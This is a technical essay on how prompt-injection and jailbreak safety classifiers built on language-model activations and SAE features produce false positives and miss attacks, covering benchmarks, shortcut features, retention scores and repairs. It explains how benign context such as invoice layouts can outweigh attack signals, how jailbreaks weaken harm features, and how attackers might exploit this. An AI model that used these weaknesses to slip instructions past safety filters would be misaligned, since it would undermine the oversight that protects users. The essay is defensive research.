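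Each probe learned from one malicious and one benign dataset. The malicious ones included AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, and the benign ones included Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions. The accuracy figures measure different things depending on the test:

| Test prompts | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from both training datasets | Share that the probe labelled correctly | Above 98% |
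| The same, with naive Bayes instead of a probe | Share that naive Bayes labelled correctly | 84–100% |
| Malicious prompts from unseen datasets | Share flagged | 0–43% |
| Benign prompts from an unseen dataset | Share passed | 79–95% |
| Malicious prompts made harmless, same structure | Share passed | 8–37% |
| The harmless prompts, reworded | Share passed | 83–100% |
| Benign prompts with alarming words | Share flagged | 40–80% |

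The naive Bayes classifier used only counts of words and short phrases, yet most of its results were above 95%. Word counts are therefore nearly enough to tell the datasets apart, so high accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets is no evidence that a probe recognises harm. The probe may not use the same words as naive Bayes, though, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy with different features.

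In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct verdict on these prompts is benign, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. Low accuracy on this test is therefore the sign of a problem, although one caption in the paper seems to treat high accuracy that way.

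GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the typical phrasing. The Llama 3.1 8B probe trained with AdvBench and Alpaca flagged 79.4% of the harmless prompts before the rewording and 4.0% after it. The topic was harmless in both versions, so the phrasing must have caused most of these false positives.

However, the effect may be exaggerated. The HarmBench results come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used the whole dataset of about 200 prompts rather than a held-out fifth. If so, most of the harmless prompts were near copies of malicious prompts that the probe had trained on. Training on a single malicious dataset also makes it easy for a probe to learn that dataset's style. Fomin's probe learned from many datasets, so its false positive rate on prompts like these could be much lower, but nobody has published a test of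 this.

For the alarming words, Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts in XSTest, a public test set with questions such as "How to kill a Python process". When asked directly, three of the language models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, two benign and two malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use that ability, although this comparison didn't include the XSTest prompts or the harmless rewrites.

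These experiments show that phrasing and vocabulary mislead the probes, but they don't show which phrases are responsible. An engineer with a classifier on SAE features could replace "bomb" with "bread" and see which positive contributions remain. If "requests for instructions" stayed at +3 while "explosives" fell to zero, the engineer would know to examine the first feature next.

### Benchmarks of harmless prompts with suspicious words

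Over-defence means flagging harmless prompts because they resemble attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for it called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in prompt injections and benign prompts to find trigger words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and people checked them.

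Li and Liu tested several detectors on NotInject and on separate sets of attacks. InjecGuard is their own detector.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
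| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard's 97.1% looks excellent until one sees that it flagged nearly every harmless prompt too. LlamaGuard 3 has the opposite problem.

Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5% (four prompts), and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Both increases would be expected if each trigger word added to the score, but prompts with three may also be stranger in other ways.

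A good result on NotInject doesn't rule out false positives elsewhere. Liu found that InjecGuard returns the same scores as PIGuard, the detector that reacted to YAML. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo tool outputs when there was no attack in the environment, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the agent's tasks if a single flag stops a task. Some 2026 detectors avoid this problem. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on inputs like those an agent reads, flagged none of these outputs and still caught 82.2% of AgentDojo attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

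### Repairs and their cost

The most common fix is to add benign examples that contain the misleading cue and retrain the classifier. Li and Liu found the cues for InjecGuard by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noting which ones it flagged. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained the model from scratch. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing model on the new data only reduced the false positive rate to 31.9%.

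For a classifier that adds up contributions, the engineer can skip the token search and collect examples, preferably real prompts, from the largest groups in the review. Shire and Kim added 419 benign examples, written to resemble attacks, to the training data of a fine-tuned text classifier. This reduced the share of a similarly written test set that it flagged from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public datasets, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, so testing only on similar examples would have missed the remaining false alarms. Performance stayed the same on ordinary test data but fell slightly on medical, legal, financial and programming text.

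Another repair is to remove the feature. If the engineer sets its coefficient to zero and changes nothing else, signed contributions show in advance exactly how many caught attacks the classifier would miss. The engineer subtracts the feature's contribution from the logit of each caught attack and counts how many fall below the threshold. Retraining without the feature is usually better, but then other coefficients change, and a related feature may take its place. The engineer also needs to know whether the feature is a shortcut or real evidence, and leave-one-dataset-out testing can help determine this. Li and Liu tried a general method for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts. It cut false positives on NotInject to 13.3%, but it also lowered the share of attacks caught by 10.4 percentage points.

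Raising the threshold only removes false positives with small margins. In one run of Shire and Kim's best classifier, 32.1% of the benign stress-test prompts scored at least 0.9 and 62.8% scored at most 0.1. The other 5.1% fell in between, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have removed at most one in seven false positives. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold from 0 to 1 for three classifiers. No threshold brought any classifier's false positives on the 872 public prompts down to 10% while keeping its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, at 0.95 or higher.

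Engineers should compare a repaired classifier with the original at the same false positive rate, because retraining can shift all the scores. Liu's YAML edit, for example, cut PIGuard's false positives by two thirds at the default threshold. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 3.0% of attacks after the edit, compared with 2.1% before. The edit lowered the scores of benign outputs without making them much easier to separate from attacks.

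The attacks in this comparison should come from datasets that were not used in the repair, and there should be enough of them to measure a small loss in detection. With 100 attacks, a loss of two percentage points is only two prompts. The new classifier can also miss an entire type of attack even when the average loss is small, so it helps to read the contributions for every attack that the old classifier caught and the new one misses.

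The engineer should also repeat the false positive review after adding attacks to the training data. When Li and Liu added example injections in 17 formats, including emails, tables and code, the share of attacks InjecGuard caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of harmless NotInject prompts it flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%.

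## How can benign features outweigh the signs of an attack?

A classifier that adds up feature contributions can detect clear signs of an attack and still miss it. Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Features for that instruction raise the score, but features for invoices, greetings and table layouts may lower it by more. "Spurious benign dominance" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, for misses in which features unrelated to intent, such as format or topic, lower the score by more than real signs of attack raise it.

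### Two misses with the same score

To recognise this kind of miss, an engineer adds up the positive contributions (M) and the negative contributions (B) separately. The logit is then M + B + the intercept. These made-up attacks have the same logit, and the classifier passes both as benign:

| | Outweighed attack | Unseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious total (M) | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Benign total (B) | −3.5 | −0.8 |
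| Intercept | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Logit | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Logit without B | +2.0 | −0.7 |

A miss with a large B isn't necessarily spurious, because some benign evidence is relevant to intent. Suppose that email layout and invoices contribute −2.6 of the outweighed attack's benign total, and a "security advice" feature contributes −0.9. The security feature could be a fair reason to doubt that the text is an attack. Without the −2.6 from layout and invoices, the logit would be +1.1 and the classifier would flag the email. If they had contributed only −1.0 of the same total, the logit without them would still be negative, at −0.5, so they wouldn't explain the miss.

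A feature's relevance also depends on the type of attack. People rarely ask for bomb instructions in an invoice, so an "invoice" feature may be reasonable evidence against a harmful request. But it isn't evidence against an indirect injection, because those are hidden in documents like invoices. A classifier with one coefficient per feature has to use the same coefficient for both types of attack.

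Large contributions like those in Fomin's roleplay jailbreak may also occur on harmless prompts, so M and B need a baseline as well. The engineer should subtract the average M and B of ordinary benign prompts before concluding that the classifier detected an attack.

### Why the repairs differ

For the outweighed attack, the engineer needs to weaken the link between the format and the benign label. One way is to add pairs of emails to the training data that share a format, one with an attack and one without, so that the format no longer predicts the label. Shire and Kim note that researchers have used this approach, counterfactual data augmentation, to reduce text classifiers' reliance on misleading words. Another way is to score each part of the email separately, so that an invoice table can't offset an instruction further down.

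Neither repair to the benign side would help with the unseen attack, because its logit would still be −0.7 if every benign contribution disappeared. The engineer should check whether the features that are active on similar attacks the classifier caught are also active on this one. If they are active but have small coefficients, more labelled examples may be enough. If they are inactive, the classifier may need activations from another layer or token, or a different SAE.

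Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch both attacks, but it would also flag every benign prompt that scores above 0.15. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that the scores of attacks and harmless look-alikes overlap so much that no threshold gives both a high detection rate and few false positives.

Zenity Labs describes another repair, called Delta-sim. An engineer runs a classifier on malicious prompts only, separates the attacks it catches from those it misses, and trains the model to move the activations of the missed attacks toward those of the caught ones. Zenity Labs assumes the model already represents what makes a prompt malicious, which is more plausible for outweighed attacks than for unseen ones. The training could also move the activations of harmless emails that resemble the missed attacks, so the engineer should check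 for new false positives.

### Changing the format while keeping the intent

The contributions show that "email layout" lowered the score, but not whether it would do so regardless of intent. To find out, the engineer can take an attack that the classifier missed, write a version in another format, and do the same with a harmless instruction in the same place. These made-up results continue the example of the outweighed attack:

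| Version | M | B | Intercept | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in an invoice email | +3.0 | −3.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Attack in plain notes | +3.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| Harmless instruction in an invoice email | +0.5 | −3.4 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Harmless instruction in plain notes | +0.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Changing the format raises the logit by 2.6 whether or not the instruction is harmful, and nearly all of the increase comes from B. The benign evidence therefore reflects the format. The attack raises M by 2.5 in both formats, so the evidence of an attack is equally strong in each.

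If the attack in the email had an M of only +0.7, compared with +3.1 in the notes, the email would be suppressing the signs of attack instead of outweighing them. We can't tell from the logit alone which of the two is happening.

The new version has to keep the instruction in material that the agent retrieves, because moving it into the user's message might make it an ordinary request, which would change the correct label. The engineer can test the topic the same way, for example by changing the invoice to a travel itinerary.

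Tests that make small changes to a prompt need controls. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests the opposite error, in which defences reject harmless inputs. Inserting one word that is common in attacks raised rejection rates by 40–50%, while comparable words that are not typical of attacks had no such effect. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, defences often rejected the second more than half the time, although they handled it correctly on its own. An edit that changes the format should therefore keep the instruction in the same position, because a change in position could otherwise explain the result.

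### The evidence from BIPIA

BIPIA seems likely to produce this kind of miss because its attacks are instructions inside emails, code and tables. In Fomin's version, the instructions always come at the end. When Fomin trained the raw probe without BIPIA and then tested it on BIPIA, the AUC was 0.655, the lowest among the six datasets that contain both benign and malicious prompts. The threshold with the highest F1 score was 0.01, or a logit of −4.6. Many of the attacks must therefore have had very low scores. This would happen if the surrounding text outweighed the instruction, but Fomin didn't break those scores down into contributions, so they could also have other causes.

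The best threshold, 0.01, is weak evidence because 95.3% of BIPIA's prompts are attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 0.976. The probe's 63.1% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 implies an F1 score of about 0.77, and Fomin reports a gain of 17 percentage points at the best threshold, which gives about 0.94. Flagging everything would have scored higher, so 0.01 was probably the lowest threshold Fomin tried.

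The threshold was 0.01 for hidden instructions, but also for all datasets together and for Deepset's dataset, in which 37% of prompts are attacks. Low scores seem to be a common problem with attacks from unfamiliar datasets.

The AUC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, but it doesn't clearly support the explanation. If the surrounding text lowered every BIPIA score by the same amount, the attacks would still rank above the benign prompts and the AUC could be high. An AUC of 0.655 suggests that the signs of attack were weak, or that the effect of the surrounding text varied enough to hide them. The effect could have varied by format. Fomin mentions benign emails in BIPIA but no benign code or tables. If the code and tables were all attacks and lowered the score more than emails did, they would reduce the AUC.

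There is less reason to think that the probe learned to treat emails in general as benign. With BIPIA left out, the training data included 10,000 benign emails from Enron and 9,998 email attacks from LLMail, so an email layout alone was a poor guide to the label. However, BIPIA's emails may look more like Enron's than LLMail's.

Unfamiliarity with BIPIA's attacks is a serious alternative explanation. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, a detector trained only on LLMail had an F1 score of 0.453 on BIPIA. Training on BIPIA raised the score to 0.738 (AUC 0.904), and training on both datasets raised it to 0.770. The surrounding text clearly doesn't make these attacks undetectable. However, the BIPIA training data could have improved the score by teaching the detector new signs of attack, reducing the influence of the benign context or introducing shortcuts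 specific to BIPIA.

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compares where several detectors make mistakes and finds that some miss attacks in long, structured material. Benign features could be outweighing the signs of an attack in these cases, but a long document can also dilute those signs or exceed the detector's input limit. Knowing where the mistakes occur isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible.

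Fomin's results on LLMail are more suggestive. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the source dataset, and the probe's detection rate on LLMail attacks rose by 21.4 percentage points. Some information about the source had probably been pushing the probe's scores for those attacks toward benign. The same change lowered the detection rate on InjecAgent attacks by 34.4 points, so removing this information doesn't help on every dataset.

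BIPIA would also allow a direct test. Fomin's SAE classifier labelled only 26.1% of BIPIA's prompts correctly, so it missed more than 10,000 attacks. Anyone who retrained it with the released code could calculate M and B for each missed attack and compare them with the totals for benign BIPIA prompts.

### When the signs of attack disappear

A jailbreak may also weaken the signs of attack. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak, using 2,020 such pairs from five jailbreak templates. They averaged each feature over the words of the request, then ranked the features by the size and consistency of the change across pairs.

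In Llama 3.1 8B, all the top 25 features weakened inside the jailbreak. Only six of them were active in any of the training jailbreaks, and the top feature's average fell from 11.9 to 2.7. The ranking would also have picked up features that grew stronger, so it wasn't selecting only for decreases. If a safety classifier relied on features like these, a jailbreak would reduce M and look like the unseen attack in the example.

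Assogba and colleagues then shifted the activations of selected features back toward their level in the plain request, a method they call CC-Delta. Llama's average safety score against jailbreaks rose from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100, and none of three measures of its usefulness fell by more than ten points. So the features, at least as a group, affect how Llama responds. This doesn't show that a separate safety classifier depends on them, because Assogba and colleagues didn't break down any classifier's score.

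Their method would also have missed much of the evidence for spurious benign dominance. It compared only the words of the harmful request, so it could not find features on the surrounding text that push the classifier toward benign. It also discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, to exclude general effects of the templates. Some of those could be the format features an engineer would want to find.

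It is also unclear what the 25 features stand for. Their labels include health-conscious drinks, musicians and Java classes, and four have no recorded examples on Neuronpedia. Twenty of them have averages between 10.7 and 11.0 on the plain requests, which would be unlikely if each measured a different sign of harm. They may all respond to something simpler, such as the position of the request, which comes first in the plain prompt but can come much later in a jailbreak. The finding is good evidence that a jailbreak changes how Llama represents the same words, but weaker evidence that recognisable signs of harm disappear.

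### When a feature changes its meaning

A small forum study of Gemma 2 2B began with an idea similar to spurious benign dominance. Jailbreaks work more often in languages with little training data, and the author suspected that this was because "distractor" features became active alongside refusal features and undermined them. These were features of the language model itself, not of a safety classifier.

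The author abandoned this explanation because the refusal features didn't have the same meaning in every language. One feature that predicted refusal in English predicted the opposite in Japanese. An apparent distractor could therefore be a separate feature that interferes with refusal, or the refusal feature in a different role.

The study is weak evidence about how often this happens. It used 200 prompts with machine translations into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, none of which is a low-resource language. Another model classified each answer as a refusal or not from its first 30 tokens, which may be too few to include a refusal after a polite opening. The author also selected features that were significant in English, so some would look weaker in the other languages just by chance.

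The problem still matters for a safety classifier because its coefficients are the same in every language. A feature with a negative coefficient pushes a Japanese prompt toward benign even if the feature represents something else in Japanese. Someone who reads Japanese should check the feature on Japanese examples before an engineer calls that contribution spurious.

### Spreading the weights evenly

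An additive filter lets benign evidence offset malicious evidence, so an attacker may be able to exploit whatever the filter treats as benign. One defence is to limit the influence of any single feature. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied this defence in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, using support vector machines that detected spam and malicious PDF files.

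Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Penalizing their total size sets many weights to zero and leaves a few important ones, while penalizing only the largest weight (the infinity norm) tends to make the weights equal in size. Demontis and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier mathematical results, that the infinity-norm penalty is the best choice against an attacker who wants to change as few features as possible.

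Demontis and colleagues tested the classifiers on spam with 200 word features and on PDFs with 114 keyword counts. As a simulated attacker changed more features, the classifier with the penalty on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly in both tests. But hardly any of its weights are zero, so a reviewer has to read many small contributions to understand a verdict. Demontis and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two penalties, which gave reasonable security with many more weights at zero.

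Evenly distributed weights don't always reliably indicate security. On the PDFs, the classifier trained with the mixed penalty was more secure than a standard support vector machine, although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the simulated attacker only being able to add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Their measure of evenness covers every kind of change, including those the attacker couldn't make in this test.

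Evening out the weights may help less when a classifier uses SAE features. The spam features were either present or absent, but an SAE activation can be large, so even a modest coefficient can produce a large contribution. The engineer would have to cap the activations too. Even then, 35 format features contributing −0.1 each would add up to the −3.5 that hid the outweighed attack.

### Removing benign contributions

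In a monotonic classifier, increasing a feature never lowers the malicious score. If the classifier is a weighted sum, it therefore can't have negative coefficients. When its features are also never negative, as with SAE activations, B is always zero, and only the intercept can push the score toward benign.

A monotonic detector would produce more false positives because it would not count benign behaviour. If a pupil really asked the earlier made-up question about poisonous gases, the homework feature's −1.9 prevented a false positive. Arp and colleagues' Android detector did count benign behaviour, and it still flagged legitimate apps that showed too little of it.

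This table compares the logits under different designs:

| Design | Outweighed attack | Unseen attack | School question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| No benign contributions | +2.0 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| No benign contributions, intercept −2.5 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Benign total limited to −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

Removing the benign contributions catches the attack they had outweighed but also flags the school question. Lowering the intercept corrects that mistake, but the classifier then misses any attack with an M below 2.5. In practice, the engineer would retrain the classifier after removing the negative coefficients, which would also change the positive ones.

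The guarantee also applies to features, not necessarily to text. If the features are plain word counts, adding text can't reduce any of them, so the score can't fall. But surrounding text can weaken a malicious SAE feature, as it may have done in Assogba and colleagues' jailbreaks. Averaging features over a long document has a similar effect. A monotonic classifier on SAE features prevents benign features from outweighing an attack, but it can still miss an attack whose signs the surrounding text has weakened.

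A limit on the benign total is less drastic. With a limit of −1.5, the classifier would catch the outweighed attack and still pass the school question, though only by 0.1. It would still miss the unseen attack, whose benign total is only −0.8. The engineer would have to choose the limit by testing it on benign prompts and attacks from datasets that weren't used to train the classifier, because a looser limit lets more attacks through and a tighter one causes more false positives.

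## How can a shortcut be told from a real sign of attack?

To look for shortcut features, an engineer can retrain the classifier several times, leaving out one dataset at a time, and compare the coefficients. If a feature's coefficient drops sharply when one dataset is left out, the feature may only distinguish that dataset from the others. But it may also be a real sign of an attack that no other dataset contains, so the engineer still has to read examples and edit prompts to find out which.

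### Why pooled data rewards recognising the source

Engineers usually train safety classifiers on a pool of public datasets, many of which have only one label. In Fomin's benchmark, six entirely malicious datasets and five entirely benign ones together supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that recognises which of these datasets a prompt came from can label it correctly without any evidence about intent.

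Some sources are very easy to recognise. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to extract a password, and all its prompts share a system prompt that gives the assistant a secret password and forbids revealing it. If no benign training prompt contains anything similar, a "secret password" feature predicts the malicious label perfectly. The classifier might then flag every message to an assistant that holds a password, even a question about opening hours.

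A classifier could perform well on Fomin's datasets by identifying only the source of each prompt. Based on the datasets' sizes and labels, if it used the share of attacks in that source as its score, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and have an AUC of about 0.97.

### Testing on an unseen dataset

Standard five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Nearly every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats for each dataset. Fomin merged a set of 114 prompts into Mosscap because the two share a system prompt, so the 18 datasets gave 17 tests.

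The raw probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in LODO testing. Fomin repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 27B and two small Qwen 3.5 models. Across the four models, cross-validation overstated performance by 8 to 16 percentage points.

Six of the datasets come with an official test set. This table compares the probe's accuracy on those test sets, after training on the same source, with its accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

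| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, unseen source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

An official test set doesn't help tell shortcuts from real signs of attack if it comes from the same source as the training data. The largest gap is on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are benign, so recognising the source can't explain the gap on its own. Attacks within one dataset can also share a template or style that the benign prompts lack.

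Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap. Leaving out Mosscap removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, and a classifier may do worse on Mosscap because it never learned about that kind of attack. In another test, Fomin left out whole categories at once. When both datasets of plainly harmful requests were left out, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which suggests that training on each had improved accuracy on the other.

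The AUC of 0.912 also combines scores from 17 classifiers. If one of them generally gives lower scores than the others, the attacks in its dataset rank too low, even if it separates attacks from benign prompts well. On the other hand, some test prompts also appear in the training data, although Zenity Labs says that training never uses the test set. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts shared between the wholly benign datasets, so they probably made the LODO results look slightly too good.

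### Can a classifier identify the source?

Fomin trained a separate logistic regression to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Its cross-validated accuracy was 96.6% with SAE features and 89.1% with raw activations from layer 31. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

The information needed for a shortcut is available, but this doesn't prove that the safety classifier uses it. Some of that information must be there for legitimate reasons, because the datasets contain different kinds of attack. Any feature that detects attempts to extract a password, for example, will also help to identify the Mosscap dataset.

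### How retention works

A cue that is only a shortcut often predicts the label better in some sources than in others. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 70% of one source's texts and 90% of another's. If the classifier had no other evidence, the cue's best contribution would be ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 in the first source and ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 in the second, so no single coefficient would be right for both.

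Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that uses this instability. It penalizes the classifier when rescaling its scores would make them fit one of the training sources better. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Their classifier, like a probe, was a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They introduced shortcuts in three ways and tested on texts in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. IRM beat standard training in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data. IRM needs shortcuts that vary between the training sources, and the researchers made sure that theirs did.

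Retention looks for the same instability after training. Fomin defines it as:

r_j = minimum over i of w_j(without i) / w_j

Here w_j is the coefficient of feature j in the classifier trained on all the data, and w_j(without i) is its coefficient when dataset i is missing. These made-up coefficients show how it works with three datasets:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
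|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Secret password" | +2.0 | +0.06 | +1.9 | +2.1 | 0.03 |
| "Override instructions" | +2.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 | 0.85 |
| "Customer service" | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 | 0.80 |
| "Email layout" | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.25 |
| "Polite request" | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.48 | +0.45 | 0.90 |

The "secret password" coefficient falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without dataset A, so its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03. The retention of "email layout" is negative because its coefficient changes sign without dataset B.

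"Polite request" has the highest retention in the table, but its coefficient quadruples without dataset A. Perhaps A contains many polite, harmless requests that keep the coefficient low. Because retention uses the minimum, it can't show that a coefficient grew. An engineer should also record the largest change in either direction and the dataset whose removal caused it.

### How many of the top features are shortcuts?

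Fomin calculated retention for the top 50 features of the SAE classifier and classified the 14 (28%) that scored below 0.5 as shortcuts. On Gemma 3 27B, the share was 44%.

Fomin then grouped the features by firing ratio, which is the share of malicious prompts that activate a feature divided by the share of benign prompts that activate it.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio of 1.5 or more |
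|---|---|---|
| Retention below 0.5 | 8 pure shortcuts | 6 context-dependent shortcuts |
| Retention of 0.5 or more | 13 stable features | 23 stable features |

A pure shortcut mainly identifies a dataset, for example by its email signatures. A context-dependent shortcut is active in several datasets and much more often on attacks, but its coefficient depends on which datasets are in the training data. One such feature kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out of training. An engineer who looked only at firing ratios would mistake the six context-dependent shortcuts for good signs of attack.

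The total of 14 shortcuts is more reliable than the split between pure and context-dependent ones, which changes with the boundary chosen for the firing ratio. Moving the boundary from 1.5 to 1.0 gives 3 pure and 11 context-dependent shortcuts, while moving it to 2.0 gives 13 pure and 1 context-dependent. The firing ratio is also a poor measure for features that push toward benign. A feature that is active on half of the benign prompts and hardly any attacks has a ratio near zero, so it is counted as separating the classes weakly even though it separates them very well.

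The share of the top 50 features counted as shortcuts also depends on the retention cut-off, rising from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. One reason may be that retention takes the lowest of 18 results, which exaggerates ordinary variation. Fomin reports that coefficients varied by 16% on average between training runs. If that variation were random and roughly normal, the lowest of 18 values would typically be about 71% of the full coefficient, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count many unremarkable features as shortcuts.

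### Why low retention doesn't prove a shortcut

A real sign of attack can have low retention if only one dataset has examples of that attack. Without Mosscap, a feature for "asks for a hidden password" would appear in almost no malicious examples, so its coefficient would probably fall. Fomin links six of the 14 shortcuts to Mosscap, more than to any other dataset. Some may detect Mosscap's system prompt, which would make them real shortcuts, while others may detect attempts to get the password. Retention can't separate the two, because leaving out Mosscap removes the examples of both.

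A feature can have high retention without being a real sign of attack. If the same language model wrote the attacks in four datasets, a feature for that model's style could keep its coefficient when any one of them is left out. The engineer would have to leave out all four together to detect this. A useful second test is therefore to group datasets by how they were made and leave out one group at a time.

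Fomin found that stable features also did better than shortcuts on four other measures. For example, they were active at more even rates across the malicious datasets, with a consistency score of 0.454 against 0.146 for shortcuts. This gives some support to retention, but all the measures use the same 18 datasets, and consistency between datasets is close to what retention already measures.

### Weighting contributions by retention

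To keep shortcuts from dominating an explanation, Fomin multiplies each signed contribution by the feature's retention:

weighted contribution = z_j w_j r_j

A feature with a retention of 1 keeps its full contribution, and one with a retention of 0.03 keeps 3% of it. A negative retention would reverse the contribution's sign, so retention needs a lower limit of zero in this method.

Fomin compared the top 20 features for each of 1,000 prompts before and after weighting. The list changed for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and their replacements averaged 0.990. Fomin takes this as confirmation that the weighting systematically filters out features that depend on a dataset.

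However, the direction of that difference follows from the arithmetic. If feature A has a larger contribution than feature B before weighting but a smaller one after it, B must have a higher retention score, because nothing else has changed. This would be true even if the retention scores were random numbers. The 98.1% figure is not very informative either, because a single change among 20 features is enough to count. A better test would check whether the weighted list helps people predict how the classifier behaves on a new dataset.

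A made-up false positive shows what the weighting can hide. A customer asks a shop's assistant, "Can I ignore your last email?", and the assistant's system prompt happens to contain a password. The features have the same retention as in the earlier table:

| Part of the sum | Contribution | Retention | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Secret password" | +3.0 | 0.03 | +0.09 |
| "Override instructions" | +1.0 | 0.85 | +0.85 |
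| "Customer service" | −1.5 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| Intercept | −1.0 | Not applicable | −1.00 |
| Total | +1.5 | | −1.26 |

The classifier's logit is +1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so it flags the question. The weighted terms add up to −1.26, or a probability of 0.22. They no longer explain the verdict because the classifier never calculated that sum.

The weighting also moves the cause of the false positive to the bottom of the list. Without "secret password", the logit would be −1.5 and the classifier would pass the question. An engineer who read only the weighted contributions would probably blame the word "ignore" and collect more harmless prompts that contain it, which wouldn't solve the problem.

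For debugging, the report should show the raw contribution with the retention beside it. A large contribution with low retention is the first thing to investigate. The contribution weighted by retention is more useful for other tasks, such as choosing which flags need a second check because little of their evidence would survive a change of training data.

The engineer can also do that check with exact sums. Calculating retention requires a set of classifiers, each trained with one dataset left out, so the engineer can keep them and run the prompt through all of them. If the logit is about +1.5 in every classifier except the one trained without Mosscap, where it is −1.4, the verdict depends on Mosscap. Each classifier's signed contributions add up to its own logit.

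### Why deleting the shortcuts changed so little

When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts, the mean AUC over the six datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Deepset improved by 2.8 points and Jayavibhav got worse by 2.4. The nearly unchanged mean suggests that the shortcuts were not the main reason for poor results on unseen datasets.

Fomin attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information. For example, three features might be active on almost every Enron email: one for forwarded messages, one for office signatures and one for energy trading. If each contributes −1.0, deleting the signature feature still leaves −2.0. If the engineer then retrains the classifier, the other two coefficients can grow in magnitude until the total is close to −3.0 again.

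Deleting 14 features would also leave most of the shortcuts in place, since 43% of the top 200 features (about 86) had a retention below 0.5.

The choice of test data also affects whether deleting a shortcut changes the AUC. Fomin links 11 of the 14 shortcuts to three wholly malicious datasets, so none of the three can have an AUC of its own. If a feature for Mosscap's system prompt is inactive on the six test datasets, deleting it can't change their AUC. Deleting it would help on harmless messages to assistants that hold a password, but the six datasets may contain few or none of these.

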